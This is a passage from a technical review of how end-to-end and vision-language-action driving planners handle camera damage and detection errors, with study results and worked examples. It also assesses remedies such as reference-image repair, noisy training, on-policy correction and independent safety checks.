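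| Images | Collision rate | New | Resolved | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.1% | – | – | – |
| Clean, second run | 16.0% | 2 | 3 | +0.05 m |
| Dirt over the hazard | 20.9% | 39 | 6 | +0.64 m |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 | −0.03 m |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | 19.9% | 34 | 8 | +0.07 m |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 | 23 | +0.15 m |
| Strong glare over the hazard | 20.9% | 44 | 11 | +0.85 m |
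| Strong glare over the hazard, latest image only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 | +0.87 m |
| Fog | 20.2% | 42 | 14 | +0.07 m |
| Rain | 16.6% | 30 | 27 | +0.32 m |

Hiding the hazard from AutoVLA raised its collision rate by four to five percentage points, while the same damage elsewhere in the image made no significant difference. AutoVLA mostly planned as if the road were clear. In 92% of the new collisions caused by dirt, its plan covered more distance than the one it made from clean images, and the average increase across all these collisions was 5.4 metres.

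Moderate glare away from the hazard added collisions in 20 scenes and removed them in 23. Running the model twice on clean images changed the outcome in only 5 scenes, so the glare affected many individual plans. Guo and Song's conclusion that damage away from the hazard leaves the plan unchanged is therefore true only on average.

Clean earlier images also help less than the collision rate suggests. When strong glare affected only the latest image, the collision rate hardly rose, but the share of plans that came within two metres of the hazard went from 10.9% to 14.4%.

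The other two VLAs, Qwen-Drive and Impromptu-VLA, behaved differently. Qwen-Drive receives the same camera images as AutoVLA, while Impromptu-VLA receives only the current front image and a text description of the car's recent motion. The next table shows the change in collision rate, in percentage points, and then the change in planned distance.

| Model | Dirt over the hazard | Dirt elsewhere | Moderate glare elsewhere | Fog |
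|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | +4.8, +0.64 m | +0.7, −0.03 m | −0.4, +0.15 m | +4.1, +0.07 m |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.6, −1.10 m | −0.1, +0.02 m | +2.8, +0.41 m | +8.7, +0.23 m |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0, +0.62 m | 0, +0.42 m | 0, +0.06 m | 0, +0.63 m |

Qwen-Drive slowed down when dirt covered the hazard, and its collision rate did not rise significantly. Glare away from the hazard, however, did raise its collision rate significantly. Impromptu-VLA planned to travel farther when dirt hid the hazard. Dirt elsewhere increased the planned distance by about two-thirds as much, but that increase was not significant on the 134 scenes available for this model. The model's plans last only three seconds and never reached a hazard, so its collision rate is a poor measure of its safety.

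Qwen-Drive may have slowed because it detected that part of the view was missing. It may also have treated the dark patch in its lane as an obstacle, which would be a false detection. The patch on the far side of the image does not rule this out, because an obstacle there would not be in the car's way. Adding the same patch to a lane known to be empty would help distinguish the two explanations. Slowing down was also not enough to prevent additional collisions at night. On 1,004 scenes from real night recordings, dirt over the hazard gave Qwen-Drive a collision rate 9.0 points higher than dirt elsewhere. The night-time difference for AutoVLA was 4.4 points.

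### Pulling away into a stopped car

AutoVLA had a collision rate of 16.1% on clean images, and most of these collisions began with the car almost stationary. In Guo and Song's breakdown by speed, the clean collision rate was 37.2% in the 247 scenes where the car was moving at less than 0.5 m/s, compared with 4.3% in the other 441. The slow scenes therefore account for about 92 of the 111 clean collisions. This suggests a different cause from the one Guo and Song propose, which is that the planner keeps its current speed until it reaches a car that the human driver stopped behind.

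At 0.5 m/s a car covers only 2.5 metres in five seconds, and in about 89 of the 111 cases the nearest hazard was 10 to 20 metres away, so most of these plans must have had the car pull away and accelerate into the vehicle ahead. Zhu and colleagues found the same fault when they tested 13 released end-to-end planners, including AutoVLA, on their own recorded drive. The most common failure was driving into a stopped vehicle when a queue started to move. Nine of the planners did this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

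Most of the collisions added by dirt over the hazard also came from scenes where the car was stationary, with a net increase of about 20 in those scenes and 13 in the others. The finding therefore partly reflects a car setting off because the dirt hides the vehicle in front.

All these plans are open-loop. Collisions within the first three seconds were rare in every condition, so a moving car would have replanned several times before most impacts. Replanning would help if the hazard became visible again, but not if the dirt stayed over it. The statistical tests also treat the scenes as independent, although several can come from the same wait behind the same car, so the p-values, many below 0.001, probably overstate the certainty.

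### Restoring the last clean image

Because clean earlier images reduced the damage, Guo and Song developed temporal reference fill (TRF), which repairs the images and leaves the planner unchanged. TRF stores the last clean image from each camera as a reference. It compares each new image with this reference, block by block, and flags blocks that have become saturated or lost their texture. If the flagged blocks cover up to a quarter of the image, TRF fills them from the reference; otherwise, it replaces the whole image with the reference.

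The main tests used 600 scenes and a reference that was two seconds old. TRF lowered AutoVLA's collision rate from 21.0% to 16.0% with dirt over the hazard and from 20.8% to 16.0% with strong glare. On clean images, the rate fell from 16.3% to 14.8%, which was not significant. Qwen-Drive had already slowed down for dirt. TRF restored its usual speed, and its collision rate rose from 3.3% to 4.2%, which was also not significant. At night, with dirt over the hazard, TRF lowered the collision rate from 22.9% to 19.2% for AutoVLA and from 13.9% to 7.0% for Qwen-Drive.

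A later version, TRF-G, sends foggy images to a dehazing filter, because real fog would also cover the earlier image. The researchers finalized this version before running it on 599 new scenes.

| Model and images | No repair | TRF-G |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, clean | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| AutoVLA, dirt over the hazard | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| AutoVLA, strong glare over the hazard | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-Drive, clean | 5.2% | 4.3% |
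| Qwen-Drive, dirt over the hazard | 13.4% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-Drive, strong glare over the hazard | 11.5% | 7.7% |

The improvements with dirt were significant for both models, but the improvement with glare was significant only for Qwen-Drive. On AutoVLA, with dirt covering the hazard, TRF-G beat four recent learned methods for restoring images or video. Methods that use only the current image cannot recover a pedestrian who is completely hidden in it.

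The repair has similar weaknesses to a tracker that keeps a lost object on its list. A pedestrian who steps into the road after the last clean image is absent from the restored one, so the repair causes a miss. A car that has since driven away remains in the restored image as a ghost. Using a two-second-old reference image matters little at the main scenes' median speed of 1.9 m/s, because the ego vehicle moves less than four metres in that time, but at 50 km/h it would move 28 metres. If dirt stays on the lens, the reference also gets older every second, which the fixed two-second tests do not cover.

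### Damaging the whole image

RoboDriveBench, Liao and colleagues' benchmark, corrupts entire images from nuScenes. It covers darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur at three severity levels, with 5,689 frames for each type. The path error in this table is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds. The corrupted figures are averages over the three severity levels. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA are vision-language models that Liao and colleagues rebuilt from published descriptions.

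| Model | Path error: clean | Fog | Motion blur | Collision rate: clean | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.81 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 0.56% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.75 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.62% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.81 m | 0.77 m | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.38% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.08 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.54% |

Fog increased UniAD's path error by 23% and its collision rate more than fourfold, from 0.13% to 0.56%. Both rates correspond to a small number of frames, about 7 and 32 of the 5,689.

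Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based models are more robust to corrupted images. They measure robustness by dividing the collision rate on corrupted images by the rate on clean images, with an extra penalty for invalid outputs. UniAD scores 431% in fog and OpenEMMA about 100%, although the two models' collision rates in fog are nearly the same. OpenEMMA scores better because it already performs poorly on clean images, as the researchers acknowledge.

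RoboDriveBench is an open-loop test. Bench2Drive-Robust (2026), as Guo and Song describe it, tests end-to-end models in closed loop with failed camera streams, errors in the ego state and delayed control. The ego-state errors are useful because a model that relies heavily on its own motion could pass the camera tests but fail these. One of the closed-loop attacks in *AD2*, by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, adds ghost objects to the camera images.

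### Why a small path error can hide more collisions

An average over thousands of frames gives little weight to the few with a collision. Fog added collisions in 0.43% of UniAD's frames. Even if the plan in each of those frames moved five metres further from the human path, the average path error would rise by only 0.02 metres. Like the imitation loss, path error is the same whether a deviation leads towards another road user or away from one.

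In HIDE, image faults that raised AutoVLA's path error by similar amounts had different effects on its collision rate. Dirt over the hazard and brief, strong glare in the latest image each raised path error by 0.08 metres, but the dirt raised the collision rate by 4.8 points and the glare by 0.4. Rain raised path error by 0.10 metres and the collision rate by 0.4 points. The metric's time window also matters, because path error covered only the first three seconds of each plan, while the clean plans that hit something had their first collision after a median of 4.5 seconds.

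Small errors can also build up in closed loop, as the excess speed did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. To measure that excess, they kept the camera images fixed, varied the speed given to their camera-based planner and compared this input with the speed at the start of the plan. The released model planned to go 0.18 m/s faster than the given speed, and after further imitation training the difference was 0.64 m/s. Such errors barely changed a standard score for whole plans. Making the first part of the human driver's path 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average.

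*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that a camera disturbance's effect on the model's output was only a limited guide to closed-loop behavior. With lidar, some disturbances that affected the model fairly strongly caused no failures at any intensity, while others led to collisions even though detection seemed only slightly worse.

### Copying the car's own motion

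Some models change little under image corruption because they make little use of the images. The underlying problem, causal confusion, is older than these end-to-end driving models. It occurs when an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings very well but is useless on the road, where the light comes on only after the network itself brakes.

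The copycat problem is a form of causal confusion in which the planner learns to predict the next action from the expert's past motion. Drivers mostly continue what they were doing a moment ago, so a planner that repeats the last action gets a low training loss. But it fails when the action has to change, such as when a pedestrian steps out.

One example may be the planner that Cheng and colleagues tested on nuPlan in 2023, which received past motion and did well only in open loop. They also found a shortcut in a version that received only the current state. When they changed the steering angle in its input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, it planned a path off the road. To keep the planner from depending on speed, acceleration and steering, they randomly withheld these inputs during training. In one comparison, this raised the closed-loop score from 83 to 86 with recorded traffic and from 75 to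 81 with traffic that reacted to the car.

The best-known evidence on end-to-end models concerns nuScenes. AD-MLP, a small network from 2023, achieved strong open-loop results on that dataset by planning from the car's past motion without camera images. Zhiqi Li and colleagues raised the resulting question in the title of their 2024 paper, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* A good result on a test is weak evidence of good perception if a planner without cameras can also do well on it.

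The criticism applies less to harder scenes. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recreated 800 traffic scenes from 15 real intersections in CARLA and trained several models on them.

| Model | Average path error, open loop | Success rate, closed loop | Success at red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 5% |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 23% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 100% |

Past motion alone was nearly useless here. Yu and colleagues argue that open-loop tests can still be informative if the scenes are varied enough, but these tests have limits. UniAD drove better than VAD despite having a higher path error.

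A planner with camera input can still learn the shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues trained a released camera-based planner further on ordinary human driving, it learned to infer braking from the car's own acceleration, which often shows that a driver who is about to slow down has already begun to. They changed the acceleration input while keeping the camera images fixed, and found that the planner slowed down because of that input rather than anything in the scene.

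To remove the shortcut, they calculated the ego state only from past positions. They also set the acceleration to zero in half of the training samples and added random noise to it in the rest.

### Robustness and insensitivity

A test that only adds perception errors can give the same score to a robust planner, which responds to real hazards but not to the errors, and an insensitive planner, which responds to neither.

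An original example with invented numbers shows how training can produce insensitivity. A planner predicts the expert's acceleration from two clues. One is the car's current acceleration *a*, which in the training data differs from the expert's next action by a random error with standard deviation 0.3 m/s². The other is *z*, the acceleration that the camera images call for, with an error of 1 m/s². If the errors are independent and the weights add up to one, the combination with the lowest squared error is

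$$\hat u=(1-w)\,a+w\,z,\qquad w=\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+1^2}\approx 0.08$$

Suppose the car is travelling at constant speed, so *a* = 0, and a ghost appears in the images that would require braking at 6 m/s² if it were real. The planner brakes at only 0.5 m/s², so the ghost has little effect, but it would brake just as weakly for a real stopped car because the inputs would be the same.

Removing *a* from the input raises *w* to 1, and the planner then brakes at 6 m/s² for both real cars and ghosts. It can now stop for real cars, but its response to ghosts is twelve times as strong as before. Fixing ego-state shortcuts may therefore make a planner look worse on a test that measures only its sensitivity to perception errors.

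The example also shows a limit of joint training. Once the car's own motion predicts the expert's path well, better perception reduces the planning loss only slightly, so training on this loss does little to improve the perception layers.

A test can separate robustness from insensitivity by keeping the ego state fixed and changing only the images. In each version below, the car travels at a steady 8 m/s, so its motion does not reveal what the expert did next.

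| Images | Robust planner | Insensitive planner | Responsive but not robust planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Stopped car in the lane | Brakes | Continues | Brakes |
| Empty lane with a misleading shadow | Continues | Continues | Brakes |
| Stopped car, glare elsewhere | Brakes | Continues | May continue |
| Stopped car behind dirt on the lens | Slows down | Continues | Continues |

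The stopped car in uncorrupted images is the essential control. If the planner does not brake for it, ignoring shadows and glare is not evidence of robustness. The reverse test keeps the images fixed and changes the acceleration input, as Zhu and colleagues did. A planner relies on the shortcut if it keeps slowing down on an empty road because the acceleration input indicates that it is already braking. For an object-based planner, the equivalent control is a run with an empty object list.

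Existing experiments cover parts of this test. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) replaced all of the camera images given to its end-to-end model, BridgeAD, with blank ones. The path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and the collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%, so the model uses its cameras. But more than 98% of its plans were still collision-free with blank images, so a low collision rate on nuScenes is weak evidence of good perception.

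AutoVLA is sensitive too, because hiding the hazard changed its plans. OpenEMMA is harder to judge. It receives five seconds of the car's speed and curvature but only one camera image, and corruption hardly changed its collision rate, which would fit a model that relies mainly on its own motion. But its path error rose by about 0.13 metres, and the corruption test has no version in which a hazard appears while the ego state stays the same.

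The complete test would require realistic images of the same scene with and without the hazard, which a simulator can produce. It should also continue in closed loop, since a planner that does not react to a stopped car at 30 metres may still brake for it at 15.

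## Noisy training, uncertainty inputs and independent checks

Most remedies for detection errors change how the planner is trained or what it receives as input. Others leave the planner unchanged and intervene while the car is driving, for example by braking when a separate check predicts a collision.

### Adding noise to the training objects

Engineers can add errors to the ground-truth object data during training by inserting false objects, deleting real ones, or shifting positions and speeds, while keeping the expert's path as the correct answer. This requires no detector or new recordings, but too much noise can teach the planner to ignore real objects.

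Take the car from the doubtful-box example, travelling at 8 m/s, with an expert who stops only for real objects. Suppose a real stopped car occupies a certain spot in the lane in a share *r* of the training frames, and the software inserts a ghost at that spot in a share *g* of the other frames. If nothing distinguishes the ghosts from real cars, the share of boxes there that are real is

$$p=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,g}$$

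The table uses invented numbers, with *r* = 2%.

| Ghosts inserted (*g*) | Boxes that are real (*p*) | Planned speed, squared error | Planned speed, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.4 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1% | 67% | 2.6 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 3% | 40% | 4.8 m/s | 8 m/s |
| 10% | 17% | 6.6 m/s | 8 m/s |

If the detector on the road produces ghosts at that spot in only 0.1% of frames, 95% of its boxes there are real. A planner trained with 3% ghosts and an absolute-error loss would still drive towards those boxes at full speed. Adding extra noise as a safety margin therefore makes this planner more dangerous. Confidence scores reduce the problem if ghosts score lower than real objects, as they did in the Soft BEV experiment.

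Deleting an object from the training input can remove the reason for the expert's braking while leaving the braking itself in the data. The best remaining clue is then often the car's own deceleration, so training on such data strengthens the copycat shortcut. Deleting the object from only some frames of its history avoids this because the other frames still show the cause, and the planner can learn to keep braking through a short dropout.

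Training on noisy speed measurements weakens the planner's reaction to speed differences. Suppose the lead car's speed relative to the ego vehicle has a standard deviation of 3 m/s in the training data, and the added noise has the same standard deviation. Under squared error, the best estimate of the true difference is then half the measured one. If the detector is accurate on the road, the planner reacts to a car that is 6 m/s slower as if it were 3 m/s slower. If the training noise had a standard deviation of 1 m/s instead, the planner would react as if the car were 5.4 m/s slower.

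*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data* (2020) added random errors to the measured states during training, then tested the policies with larger errors. Performance changed little until the errors reached about seven times the training level. These policies learned from a reward rather than from an expert. The noise only distorted existing measurements, so the result does not cover false or missed detections.

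### Training on the detector's own output

Recording the detector's output alongside the expert's driving exposes the planner to false and missed detections at their natural rates, so *p* is the same in training as on the road. *Perception Imitation* (2023) tested this on a simple loop road in CARLA with randomly placed vehicles. When given a detector's output, planners trained on that output drove better than planners trained on annotated objects. Planners trained on the output of a learned error model performed closer to the detector-trained planners than the annotation-trained ones did.

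This data still has the contradictory labels described earlier, which Bühler and colleagues warn can make learning harder or produce a wrong policy. Engineers also have to keep the raw sensor data and retrain the planner whenever they change the detector, to avoid a mismatch between the two.

### Perturbing the car's path

An early attempt to make imitation more robust changed the car's position instead of altering the objects around it. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained an object-based planner at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. In some examples, they displaced the car by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. In half of the examples, they withheld the car's past positions so the planner could not simply continue its recent motion.

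In 20 tests, the planner started off-centre on the approach to a curve. It never recovered when trained without the perturbed paths, and recovered about half the time when trained with them. The final version, which also had a loss for overlapping other objects and skipped the imitation loss in a random half of the examples, recovered every time. In another set of tests, it hit a parked car 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for versions without the full set of changes.

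Path perturbation doesn't teach the planner to ignore ghosts, because it leaves the boxes unchanged and so no training example contains an added box that the expert ignored. It can help the planner recover after reacting to a ghost, but only within the range of the perturbations. The 0.3-second swerve calculated earlier moves the car 18 centimetres, which is within that range. The one-second swerve moves it two metres, which is outside the range, and so is coming to a stop for a ghost.

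The overlap loss adds some of the collision penalty that the imitation loss lacks, but it can penalise safe driving if the recorded boxes are wrong. Bansal and colleagues took their boxes from a perception system. If such a recording contains a false detection, the loss penalises the planner for driving through it, even though the human did so safely. Feeding the planner the detector's output but calculating the overlap from corrected labels would avoid this.

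### Correcting the planner on its own drives

On-policy correction lets the planner drive, then trains it on the actions an expert would have taken in the situations it reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this approach, known as DAgger, in 2010 to limit compounding errors. It needs an expert that can label a very large number of situations, which is impractical for human drivers.

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) trains a camera-based end-to-end model, the student, to imitate an expert program. The expert learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator without images, and it reads the map and the true bounding boxes. The student drives in a second simulator that renders images from real recordings. At each step, the software copies the student's situation into the expert's simulator, lets the expert drive on from there, and uses the expert's path as the student's target.

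They tested two students on 441 scenes, each 20 seconds long. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise, the score depends on the car's progress.

| Training | LTFv6 (a TransFuser model) | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Further imitation of recorded drives | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Own drives, with targets that return to the recorded path | 32.9% | 30.7% |
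| Own drives, with the expert program's targets | 41.8% | 37.1% |

The share of scenes with an at-fault collision also rose for LTFv6, from 10.2% to 23.4%. Da Col and colleagues attribute the rise to the car driving further before a scene ended, and report that the distance between collisions was similar to before.

An expert that reads true boxes helps with false braking. If the student stops for a ghost, the expert's target is to set off again, a correction that is absent from recordings of competent drivers. The imitation gap remains for missed objects, because the expert brakes for a pedestrian the student may be unable to detect. Training updated only the planning layers, so it could not improve perception. None of the tests inserted ghosts or deleted objects, so the size of either effect is unknown.

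For VaVAM, two passes through the training scenes took 17 hours on eight data-centre GPUs, mostly spent rendering and running the model. Training the expert took another 30 hours on one consumer GPU. In a separate comparison without images, on-policy correction needed 6,800 simulated drives to reach 95% of the expert's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

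Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a planner to maximise a reward, which can penalise a collision far more heavily than a needless stop. The heavier penalty also makes excess noise less harmful. With 10% ghosts in the earlier table, only 17% of the boxes are real, but a planner whose reward penalises a crash 100 times as heavily as a needless stop would still stop for every box.

A planner can learn to handle perception errors in simulation only if the simulation contains them. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners that learned by driving among copies of themselves with perfect knowledge of the scene. The researchers want to use them in real traffic in Tartu, Estonia, and conclude that training must first include occlusions and detection noise.

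For end-to-end models, the evidence concerns damaged images. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language-action driving models on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans from 0 to 100 while other traffic replays its recorded motion. A model trained to imitate experts on clean images scored an average of 2.20 points lower when the images were blurred or darkened. Including both kinds of damage in imitation training reduced the drop to 0.38 points without lowering the clean score. The benefit carried over to motion blur but hardly at all to image noise or heavy compression.

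Adding RL after imitation raised scores on clean images by 4.1 to 4.8 points in one family of models. It reduced the drop in score caused by damaged images for Qwen-Drive but increased it for NoRD. When Fu and colleagues applied RL to the model that had trained on damaged images, the drop caused by blur and darkness grew from 0.38 to 0.84 points. Under blur, the plans made slightly more progress but left less time to collision and caused more crashes.

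A small drop in performance on damaged images can also mean that a model makes little use of its cameras. Fu and colleagues measured this by replacing every image with plain grey. RL increased the resulting drop in all seven pairs of models they compared, so RL-trained models may be more sensitive to damaged images partly because they use the images more. RL also made consecutive plans less consistent. In the ReCogDrive family, a comfort score based on that consistency, which was not part of the reward, fell from above 85 to below 28. A car that follows such plans may drive as erratically as one with flickering detections.

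### Passing uncertainty to the planner

A detector can give the planner confidence scores, a probability for each class, or the likely size of its position errors. It can also pass on low-confidence boxes that a threshold would discard, which gives the planner weak evidence of some objects that would otherwise be missed. None of this helps when the detector produces no box for an object.

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, tested the value of such information in CARLA. They trained an RL planner to control a car's speed on a straight road while vehicles in the car's lane were hidden from the planner's input. Without further information, the planner drove defensively. When the input also indicated which vehicles were hidden, it generally finished faster and still adapted to the risk. A real perception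 system could not supply this signal, because it would have to detect the vehicles it had missed.

A more realistic test used class probabilities, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned networks that forecast the motion of other road users. HAICU is similar to Trajectron++ but also accepts class probabilities. Both fed the same planner, an optimiser that solves for a safe path at each step, so only the forecasting was learned. A third version assumed that other road users keep a constant velocity.

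The table shows results on nuPlan. The driving scores come from closed-loop tests with reactive traffic. Negative log-likelihood is high when a forecast gave a low probability to what happened.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, 3-second horizon | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Driving score, 8-second horizon | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Progress, 8 seconds | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
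| Forecast error, best of five, 8 seconds | 4.71 m | 5.70 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood, 8 seconds | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |
| Calibration error, 8 seconds | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is well outside the standard errors of 0.04 and 0.06, but it does not show that class probabilities, the input that distinguishes HAICU, helped during driving. nuPlan doesn't contain them, so HAICU had to drive without them. Training with class probabilities on another dataset may have helped it.

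Shah and colleagues conclude that good probability estimates matter more for this planner than accurate positions. The constant-velocity forecasts are a counterexample, because they had by far the worst likelihood but led to better driving than Trajectron++ and came within about one standard error of HAICU. Trajectron++ may have done badly because its forecasts were so spread out that they left the planner little room to make progress.

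### When the confidence is wrong

A confidence score *c* is calibrated if boxes with that score are real in a share *c* of cases:

$$P(\text{real}\mid \text{score}=c)=c$$

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 90% of boxes are real and the detector gives every box a score of 0.9, the scores are perfectly calibrated but cannot separate false detections from real objects. Scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong for a particular group, such as reflections that the detector labels as cars.

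Hand-written and learned planners depend on calibration in different ways. A hand-written rule that brakes when a box's score is above 0.01 fails if boxes scored at 0.005 are real 5% of the time. A learned planner can correct for this if its training data contains the same scores, because it learns how the expert drove when a box was scored at 0.005. It fails when boxes with a given score are real more or less often than they were in training. If boxes scored at 0.3 were real 20% of the time in training but are real 70% of the time at night, a planner trained with absolute error will drive towards most of the real ones.

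For forecasts, calibration concerns the size of the region that another vehicle may enter. The planner in Shah and colleagues' study keeps the car out of a region that should contain the other vehicle with probability *p*. If the position error has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the required gap between the two vehicles is

$$m=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(1-p)}$$

At *p* = 0.95 and σ = 0.5 metres, the required gap is 1.2 metres. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, each centred in a 3.5-metre lane, pass with 1.6 metres between them, so the plan is feasible. If the forecast gives twice the true σ, the required gap is 2.4 metres and the car cannot pass. If it gives half the true σ, the planner accepts a gap of 0.6 metres.

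Shah and colleagues tested such errors by multiplying the forecast variances. Reducing HAICU's variances to a quarter raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut the time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Multiplying them by five lowered the driving score from 0.73 to 0.64. Reducing them to a third gave the best score, 0.77, although this gain is within the margin of error.

### Adapting perception while driving

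Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network while the car is driving, without labels. Fang and colleagues update about 0.003% to 0.023% of an end-to-end model's parameters in each frame. One part of their objective makes the perception outputs more decisive, and the other reduces the difference between the position the model planned earlier and the car's current position. The software keeps an update only if it reduces that difference.

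With severe noise in nuScenes images, this removed on average 36% of the increase in path error and 30% of the increase in collisions across six models. It took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame. The path average drops to 25% without one model, for which it removed 95% of an increase of only two centimetres. UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.95% to 0.72%, compared with 0.29% on clean images.

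Making outputs more decisive can worsen both ghosts and misses. The objective minimises the entropy of each probability *q*:

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Entropy is highest at *q* = 0.5, so minimising it pushes lower values towards 0 and higher values towards 1. The detection of a real pedestrian at 0.3 in fog may disappear, while a false detection at 0.7 becomes almost certain.

The comparison with the car's actual motion is meant to guard against this, but it is more informative in recordings than on the road. A human drove the car in nuScenes, so its motion reflects what the human saw. When the model is driving, the car's motion mostly reflects the model's own plan. If the model brakes for a falsely detected object and the car slows as planned, the plan and the motion agree and the error goes uncorrected. Fang and colleagues show a closed-loop case in which UniAD avoids a sideswipe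 after adaptation, but most of their evidence comes from recorded driving.

### Gating damaged sensors

Cars with cameras and lidar can rely more on one when the other fails. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an end-to-end model to estimate how unreliable each part of its camera and lidar input is. The training software damages parts of the input and uses their locations as labels. The model then gives less weight to unreliable areas and shifts weight between the two sensors.

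On CARLA's Longest6 routes, the model had higher driving scores than TransFuser, which combines the sensors without such estimates.

| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 |

The scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. The faults had different random settings but came from the same catalogue that Tao and colleagues used in training, so unfamiliar faults may be harder to handle.

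The model's estimate of unreliability rose 38-fold when something blocked a sector of the lidar's view, but only threefold for scattered false points. The blockage also affected a larger area, which may explain much of the difference. Gating is less likely to help when the sensor works properly but the scene is misleading, as with the reflections that caused the phantom obstacles in Autoware. Filling damaged image areas from an earlier frame, as in the HIDE study, has the same limitation.

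### Rule-based checks and shared failures

A rule-based check can reject a learned planner's output without changing the planner. *Mosaic* combines the learned planner FlowDrive, with added post-processing, and the hand-written planner PDM-Closed. Its check projects every road user forward at constant velocity for two seconds and rejects any plan that would cause a collision. If both plans fail, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

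In 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, the check reduced at-fault collisions from 40 to 16. With the same check, the learned planner alone had 15, so the improvement came from the check and not from having two planners. The emergency brake was active in only 0.12% of time steps.

Five of the remaining 16 collisions involved ghost objects or unstable detections that nuPlan treats as real, and another four stemmed from the constant-velocity forecast and perception noise. The check uses the same object list as the planners, so errors in that list affect it too.

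The check also depends on the tracker's speed estimates. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 m/s, and the tracker reports that a stopped vehicle 20 metres ahead is moving away at 10 m/s. The check predicts that the gap will still be 12 metres after two seconds and accepts a plan to continue, but the car would reach the vehicle in 1.4 seconds.

A check with its own sensing may behave differently.

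| Error in the planner's object list | Check that uses the same list | Check with separate sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Accepts the plan | May detect the object and brake |
| Ghost | May brake for it too | Finds nothing, but cannot cancel the planner's braking |
| Wrong speed | Predicts the wrong gap | May measure the gap correctly |

If the main detector misses 1% of objects and an independent check misses 2%, both miss the same object 0.02% of the time. But if the check misses 30% of the objects that the detector misses, perhaps because both work poorly in heavy rain, that rate rises to 0.3%. If the check uses the detector's object list, it misses every object the detector misses, so the rate is 1%.

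*Perception Simplex* (2022) proposes a separate safety layer for missed obstacles that takes over only when there is a risk of collision. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, the layer groups lidar points into obstacles with a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. Under stated conditions, it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the guarantee covers a 90-centimetre obstacle up to 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second can stop within that distance from 69 km/h. For a 50-centimetre obstacle, the guaranteed distance is 20 metres and the highest safe speed is 46 km/h.

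This layer checks only whether something is there, and its only response is a full stop, which can make the car overcautious. A different algorithm also doesn't remove faults in a shared sensor. If a reflection creates lidar points in the lane, the conventional algorithm may detect the same false obstacle as the neural detector and stop the car.

Carmakers already combine learned and conventional software. According to NVIDIA, its software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA drives with an end-to-end model and runs a classical safety system in parallel. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a similar arrangement for the 2026 S-Class. Both sources are company announcements, not measurements of safety. The classical system's protection against missed objects depends on how much of its perception is separate from the end-to-end model's.

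### Remedies for each type of error

| Error | Training | Planner input | While driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | Detector's own output; on-policy correction for setting off again | Confidence scores, if ghosts score lower | Gating, if a sensor fault is the cause |
| Brief dropout | Deleting objects from part of their history | Object history and faint boxes | Tracker coasting; separate sensing |
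| Permanent miss | Little effect beyond general caution | No effect if there is no box | Separate sensing |
| Wrong speed | Speed errors as large and persistent as the detector's | Speed uncertainty | Separate distance measurement |

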